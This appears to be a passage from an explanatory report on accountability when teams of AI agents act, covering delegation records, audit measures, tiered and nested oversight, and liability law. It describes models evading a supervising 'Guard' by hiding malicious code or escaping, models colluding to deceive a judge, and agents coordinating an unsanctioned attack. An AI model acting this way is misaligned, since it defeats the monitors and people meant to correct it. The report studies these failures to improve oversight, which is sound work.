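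In two simulated workloads where each job left many unconnected traces, grouping by trace recovered a median of 6% and 4% of a job's actions. It recovered a median of 100% in a third workload, where each job happened to leave one connected trace. The gateway's records were certain to score 100% in all three, because the correct answers also came from the gateway. The score also covers only calls that passed through the gateway, a share Mishra and Sharad set at 80% in the simulation. Their text and tables give different results for the other methods. In a separate small deployment, the records added 247 bytes per action and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls, so overhead is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

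A delegation record shows which authority an agent used, but not whether the person who granted it would have approved of how it was used. It also covers only formal delegation. In the OpenAI incident, agents took assignments from coordinators that nobody had appointed. A gateway would probably have recorded their actions as part of the test they were supposed to be taking. That record would have been correct, but it would not have shown who was organising the attack.

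### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose two measures of how well a record preserves responsibility. For each of $n$ relevant actions, let $d_i$ be the length of the true chain from the agent that acted back to the person who started the work. Let $\hat d_i$ be the length that an investigator can recover, starting from the agent. Then

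$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{number of actions with } \hat d_i = d_i}{n}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat d_i$$

Suppose four actions at the shop have chains of 3, 3, 4 and 4 parties. One log recovers 3, 3, 1 and 1 of them, so its completeness is 50% and its depth is 2. Another recovers 2, 2, 3 and 3. Its depth is higher, at 2.5, but its completeness is zero because it always omits the person at the top. A company that wants to know who is accountable should therefore look at completeness first. Nian and colleagues likewise set a minimum for completeness and use depth only as a diagnostic.

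They add three requirements for a sound audit besides tracing responsibility and recording actions. The record has to show context, such as retries and approvals. It also has to contain the facts needed to check each rule. If the shop's log has no field for approvals, nobody can use it to check whether a release was approved. Finally, the record has to resist tampering. The strongest protection links each entry mathematically to the one before, so that later changes are detectable, and adds a digital signature that outsiders can verify. Neither measure prevents an agent from writing a false entry in the first place.

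Nian and colleagues report on a tool that checks each action before it runs and keeps signed records. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Its records identified the session and the agent that acted, but not the full chain above that agent. The test supports signed logs and checks before action, but no system yet scores well on the measure most relevant to accountability.

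They also describe a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's text, so that the text can be traced when the log is missing. With teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its success at naming agents fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, though competing methods reached at most about 4%. That may give an investigator a lead, but it is far too unreliable to settle a dispute.

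### Dividing accountability by the degree of delegation

Even when the whole chain is known, responsibility must still be divided along it. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes a system that adjusts how much control an agent hands over as the risk changes. The delegation degree $\alpha$ runs from 0, where a sub-agent only recommends, to 1, where it acts without review. Sun uses these degrees to calculate each agent's share of accountability.

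Suppose the head of engineering delegates to the manager with a degree of 0.8, the manager to the coder with 0.5, and the coder to a helper agent with 0.9. Sun's chain starts with an agent, but the arithmetic is the same. Each party's share is the control it received multiplied by the fraction it kept. The last column shows a £900 loss divided in the same proportions.

| Party | Calculation | Share | Part of the loss |
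|---|---|---|---|
| Head of engineering | 1 − 0.8 | 0.20 | £180 |
| Manager | 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.40 | £360 |
| Coder | 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) | 0.04 | £36 |
| Helper | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.36 | £324 |

The shares add up to 1. However, Sun's printed definition starts with the first agent that receives work:

$$w_j = \alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_j\,(1-\alpha_{j+1}) \quad (1 \le j < k), \qquad w_k = \alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_k$$

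This leaves out the head of engineering. The printed shares always add up to $\alpha_1$, here 0.8, not to 1 as Sun claims. Adding $w_0 = 1-\alpha_1$ for the first delegator fixes the sum. The omission matters for accountability because the missing party may be the only human in the chain.

Sun also derives a ceiling on any one agent's share, $1-(1-\bar\alpha)^k$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the highest degree in the chain. For this chain the ceiling is 0.999, so it rules out almost nothing. The definition gives a lower ceiling of 0.8, because every printed share includes $\alpha_1$ as a factor.

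A party's share of delegated control doesn't measure its share of blame. If the manager gave a clear instruction and the helper ignored it, the manager would still have the largest share. If the head of engineering handed over everything without reviewing it, $\alpha_1$ would be 1 and her share would be zero. Using the formula to assign blame would therefore reward careless delegation, whereas under the contracts that Tomašev and colleagues propose, delegating work never removes liability for it. The shares also don't reflect what each party knew or whether its action made a difference, the two things Thompson thought mattered most.

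The shares could still be useful if several companies agreed in advance to divide losses by them. The companies would first have to agree on what a delegation degree of 0.5 means. Sun describes partial delegation as a blend of the sub-agent's choice and a default choice. An investment fund can put half its money into each, but the shop must either publish a program or not.

The first version of Sun's paper contains no experimental results, only plans for tests on medical, financial and educational data. According to its main safety theorem, giving safety more weight never makes delegation less safe, but the proof assumes nearly the same thing.

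### Escalation through tiers in health care

Layered supervision has more supporting evidence. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) models a team on the way a nurse refers a difficult case to a doctor and then to a specialist. One agent chooses the expertise a case needs, and another assigns agents with that expertise to up to three tiers. Each agent gives a risk level, its confidence, its reasons and a recommendation on whether to escalate. If any agent recommends escalation, the case goes to the next tier, which can accept it or send it back with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides.

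The table gives results on five sets of health-care safety tasks, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Higher scores are better.

| Tasks | One model playing several roles | Best other method | Tiered team |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | 4.49 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
| Red teaming (attempts to provoke unsafe answers) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| SafetyBench | 87.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Medical triage | 55.1 | 57.1 | 62.0 |
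| MM-Safety | 89.2 | 89.2 | 90.3 |

The tiered team came first on all five, but most of its leads over the second-best method are small compared with the reported variation. On red teaming, for example, it led by 4 points, and its own score had a margin of 3.8 points. When Kim and colleagues compared it with the best result other methods achieved on any of three models, it led on four of the five.

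Removing the lowest tier hurt results the most, and assigning stronger models to the lower tiers improved them by more than 2%. This makes sense because a higher tier can't examine a case that never reaches it. Suppose the first tier escalates 70% of dangerous cases and the second recognises 95% of those. Together they catch 66.5%. A perfect second tier would raise this only to 70%, while a first tier that escalated 90% would raise it to 85.5%. Companies that save their best model for the final review may therefore get better results by using it in a lower tier.

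In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised the team's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. That is a much larger gain than the tiers produced on the triage benchmark, although the two results come from different tests.

### When each supervisor trains the next

Some AI developers hope to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones, which would then supervise models stronger still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested oversight and estimate how often it would work. They had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading control. In one, Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard looks for it. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where the Guard's chance of winning is

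$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

with $E_H$ and $E_G$ as the two ratings in that game. Engels and colleagues then estimated the success rate of nested oversight when the strongest model is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. It was 51.7% for a debate before a judge, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden code and 9.4% for a simulated escape. The rates fell further for stronger models.

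Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the gap in general ability is 500 points and the game gives the Guard a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. If game ratings rise point for point with general ability, each of $n$ steps has a rating difference of $500/n - 200$, and the paper's formula gives the following chances.

| Steps | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
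|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |

In nested oversight, two steps are slightly better than one, but each step after that reduces the chance of success. A model that gets past its supervisor becomes the next supervisor, whereas adding a second reviewer at the shop means either reviewer can stop the same faulty code.

The percentages may not apply to real supervision, because the hidden code was simpler than real attacks and the escape was role-play. The fairly good result for debate also depends on the two debaters opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

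### Which messages count as instructions

Supervision also depends on which messages an agent treats as orders. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, an orchestrator acts as an operator or user for its sub-agents and treats what they send back as information, not instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, ranks instructions by source and by default gives no authority to quoted text, files or tool output. A sub-agent's reply that arrives as tool output would therefore have no authority.

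If the shop's coder reports "approved, publish now", a manager that follows these rules would treat this as a claim to check. The rules give a sub-agent less protection from its orchestrator's mistakes, because it has good reason to follow the orchestrator even when the orchestrator has left out something important. The rules also depend on agents knowing who sent a message, and the agent Ash accepted an impostor as its owner. Developers can train models to follow such rankings, as Wallace and colleagues did (2024, cited by Sun), but training can't block a violation the way a permission can.

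### Supervisors with the same faults

A common objection to all this layering is that the supervisors may share the faults of the agents they supervise. Different models often make the same mistakes, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a few models could make many agents fail together. A simple calculation shows how much this limits the benefit of extra layers. Suppose a fraction $s$ of dangerous errors falls in a blind spot that every layer shares, and each layer independently misses a fraction $m$ of the rest. After $n$ layers, the fraction that gets through is

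$$s + (1-s)\,m^n$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $m = 0.3$, one layer misses 37% of the errors, two miss 18% and three miss 12%. Adding more layers can't bring the miss rate below 10%. After three layers, about four-fifths of the remaining errors are in the shared blind spot, so another reviewer of the same kind would catch few of them.

Layers can still help despite this objection. In the health-care tests, separate agents on one model did better than a single agent playing several roles on the same model. Researchers can't tell from those scores whether the agents shared the remaining errors. They would have to measure how often the second tier repeats the first tier's mistakes. Giving reviewers different information, as Waites did, would not remove any blind spot in the model itself.

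Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement, such as permissions and automated tests, avoid the problem, but they enforce only rules that somebody has written down. If the head of engineering never specified when the link should expire, the shop could still release a link that lasts 15 hours, even if the permissions, records and reviewers all worked as designed.

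## Who answers among people: managers, companies and the law

Good records might show that the online shop's coder wrote the 15-hour link and its release agent published it, but the customer whose account was emptied still needs a person or company to answer for the loss. That could be the head of engineering, the shop or the company that developed the model, and managers, the public and courts may each hold a different one responsible.

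### Managers who review an "AI employee"

Some companies now list AI agents on their organisation charts, with names and job titles. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 23% said their company had AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart, and 31% said their company's leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate.

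About a week later, 857 of these managers took part in an experiment. Each had 20 minutes to check up to five job descriptions or budget documents that contained deliberate errors. Everyone received the same documents, but the researchers attributed them to either an AI tool that the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. Both employees supposedly reported to the manager and appeared on the department's chart. The managers then chose whether to request a second reviewer, and divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system and the company's leaders.

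Among the 813 managers who passed an attention check, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of a tool made no significant difference to any main outcome. It did make a difference among managers whose own companies already had agents on the chart:

| Managers at companies with agents on the chart | Drafted by an "AI tool" | Drafted by an "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the errors they caught | 37% | 30% |
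| Accuracy (F1 score) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Requested a second reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability they gave the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The F1 score here counts both missed errors and false alarms. Most press reports repeat its 16% drop. BCG, the consulting firm that employs several of the researchers, summarizes an article about the research in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026). The summary gives an 18% drop in errors found and doesn't mention that the effect was limited to a subgroup.

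These managers took less responsibility and passed on more of the checking. Wiles, interviewed in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), described this as "kicking it down the road". But some managers may have asked for a second review because they realised that they had checked badly. Those who requested one gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. On average, managers caught far fewer than half, so asking was often the right choice. In this subgroup, the AI-employee label raised the share of managers whose choice matched their performance by about 17 percentage points.

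The extra reviews could even make up for the careless first check. If a first reviewer catches a share $r_1$ of the errors, requests a second review with probability $e$, and the second reviewer catches a share $r_2$ of what remains, the total caught is

$$r_1 + (1-r_1)\,e\,r_2$$

With a second reviewer who catches 37%, the total is about 49% under either label. But the AI-employee label would require 22 more second reviews for every 100 first ones. If the second reviewer also knows that an "AI employee" wrote the document and catches only 30%, the total falls to 45%.

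### How far the experiment reaches

Everyone checked the same documents, so differences between the groups can't come from the quality of the work. This control is the main strength of a vignette experiment, in which researchers describe a situation to people and change one detail. A survey alone couldn't separate the effect of the label from everything else that differs between companies.

The comparison between companies is weaker, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign agents to real organisation charts. Companies with agents on their charts were larger, and their respondents were more often middle managers. Wiles and colleagues found that AI use, company size and working in the technology industry didn't reproduce the pattern, but they don't report checking managers' rank in the same way. The subgroup was also small, with only about 60 managers per label if it made up 23% of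 the final sample. The gap between the two kinds of company was statistically significant at the 5% level for accuracy and second reviews, but not for accountability. An effect confined to a subgroup needs to be replicated before companies rely on its size.

The task was also artificial. A manager who has worked with an agent for six months knows what mistakes it makes, and may lose a bonus or a job by missing one. The participants had 20 minutes, an invented colleague and some tickets. They also reviewed one drafter's documents, not the output of a team in which other agents had already approved the work. About a fifth of those in the AI-tool group didn't correctly report who had drafted the documents, which may have hidden part of the effect.

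The researchers recruited managers through a professional network, so the 23% figure is a share of those managers, not of all companies. The accountability scores record who managers felt was responsible, and a court or an employer may ignore those opinions.

### Blame for the nearest human

After an accident, outsiders may blame a person even if managers had thought of the machine as responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of her argument by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the human operator nearest to a failure in a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

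One of her cases is the 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. The pilots made an error, but they made it in a situation that the automation had created, after years in which automation had left them little practice at flying by hand.

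The argument is that automation spreads control over many people and machines, but investigators and reporters still look for an individual who could have prevented the failure. The operator is the easiest to find, because she was present and had the formal power to intervene, even if she had little real chance of using it well.

A person who approves the work of a whole agent team is in much the same position. Suppose the shop asks one employee to approve 200 releases in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than two and a half minutes for each. She sees a summary from the manager agent and the line "approved by reviewer, passed by tester". If the 15-hour link goes live, the record will show her name next to the last approval, but it may not show that the tester copied the coder's mistake, or that her own manager complained about delays the last time she rejected a release.

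Elish and Wiles describe problems that arise at different times, and the same employee could suffer from both. Before an accident, she checks less carefully because the work seems to belong to the agents, and afterwards everyone else treats it as hers. Wiles and colleagues call this gap between perceived and enforceable responsibility an "accountability wedge". Elish's evidence consists of selected accidents, so it shows how blame can shift to operators but not how often they are blamed more than they deserve. Some operators are careless, so to judge this employee fairly, an inquiry would have to ask what she could see, how long she had, and what would have happened if she had refused.

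### Why the company usually pays

An agent on an organisation chart isn't legally an employee. It isn't a legal person, so it can't own money, sign a contract in its own right or be sued. Anyone who suffers a loss has to claim against a person or organisation, which may be the deployer that put the agent to work, the developer that built it or a user who gave it a harmful instruction.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. It told him he could book a flight and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

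Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that another page gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

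The sum was small, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning still seems likely to extend to agent teams. A customer has no more reason to investigate which of the shop's five agents was wrong than to compare two pages of a website. However, the tribunal based its decision on a lack of reasonable care, not on a rule that companies pay for every mistake their software makes, so good tests and records would give a shop a better defence against a negligence claim.

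Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its developer, as the manufacturer, can be liable for a defect without having been negligent. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so a customer whose money was stolen would probably have to rely on contract or negligence law.

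Deployers and developers can also agree by contract who bears a loss, as in the proposals for liability along delegation chains. These contracts determine what the companies owe one another but don't usually prevent an injured customer from suing.

### What the EU requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong. It defines a deployer as a person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its authority, so an agent can't be one. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The shop's password tool probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but a team of agents that screened the shop's job applicants would.

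*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act sets out the main duties for deployers. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. *Article 14* requires the system's provider to enable overseers to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

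These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies both articles from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Companies will probably disagree about whether giving an agent team a new model counts as such a change.

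Article 26 requires that overseers have "authority" and "support", which is directly relevant to Elish's problem. An employee who can't reject a release without getting into trouble lacks that authority. The company must provide it, so assigning an overseer doesn't fulfill all of the company's obligations. The rule on logs gives weaker protection when a team's agents belong to several companies, because each deployer has to keep only the logs it controls.

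### Singapore's guidance on agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released a framework specifically about AI agents, which it has since revised. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the framework as a guide to best practice. The framework therefore has less force than the EU's Act, but companies can use it now.

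Under IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), both the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent, and recommends human approval at chosen checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and irreversible actions such as payments. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should block the action by default.

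IMDA also advises companies to audit the approvers. A low override rate, meaning that people rarely reject or change what agents propose, may show that they approve without reading. Very short response times may show the same. But override rates are hard to interpret alone. If a share $f$ of proposals is faulty and the approver catches a share $c$ of those, the override rate is roughly

$$f \times c$$

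An override rate of 2% could mean that agents are wrong 2% of the time and the approver catches every error, or that they are wrong 20% of the time and the approver catches one error in ten. The shop could tell which is true by occasionally adding a known error to the queue, as Wiles and colleagues did with their documents, and blocking it from release if the approver misses it.

IMDA recommends linking each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. This leaves a gap, because a supervising agent can help with tracing but can't be accountable, and a department may contain many people who each think someone else is in charge. The link needs to continue until it reaches a named person.

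### One owner and too much to review

Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible for its mistakes. Her co-author Matthew Kropp told Fortune (2026) that a human must be responsible for the process because an AI can't be hired, fired or given a performance review. Naming one owner for a whole team also makes it clear who is responsible for faults that arise between agents. If each of the shop's five agents had a different owner, all five owners could say that the fault arose between the agents, and the problem of many hands would return.

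A person who owns a team of AI agents may be unable to review all its work. If the team makes 1,000 changes a day and each takes three minutes to check, the owner needs 50 hours a day. Naming an owner on an organisation chart can also create false confidence. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to such a chart and assume that it satisfies the EU's rule on human oversight.

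An owner doesn't have to read everything to answer for a team. She can decide what the agents may do, who checks which work and when to stop the team. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, does this with requests to its IT department. Agents handle the 60% of requests that are low-risk and reversible, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, an agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. Humans handle the remaining 10%, including putting new code on live systems, a job the shop gives to its release agent.

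Sampling is much better at catching common faults than rare ones. If an auditor reads 50 of 1,000 actions and 2% of all actions are faulty, the chance that the sample contains at least one fault is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. If only one in 1,000 is faulty, the chance is 5%. An auditor who recognised only 41% of faults, the average for everyone in the experiment's AI-tool group, would have a 34% chance of finding at least one at the 2% fault rate. Rare but irreversible harms therefore need an automatic limit or a human checkpoint before the action, however good the audit is.

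Other people can share the work without taking over the owner's role. The accounting firm PwC Singapore uses a team of three agents to draft reports and makes one person accountable for whether the team is used responsibly. Developers maintain the agents, a risk team advises on controls, and subject specialists approve each report. This division seems sensible, as long as the owner can also refuse work that the checks can't handle. If the shop's directors double the number of releases but give the head of engineering neither more reviewers nor the power to slow the team down, the directors should answer for the faults that get through as a result.
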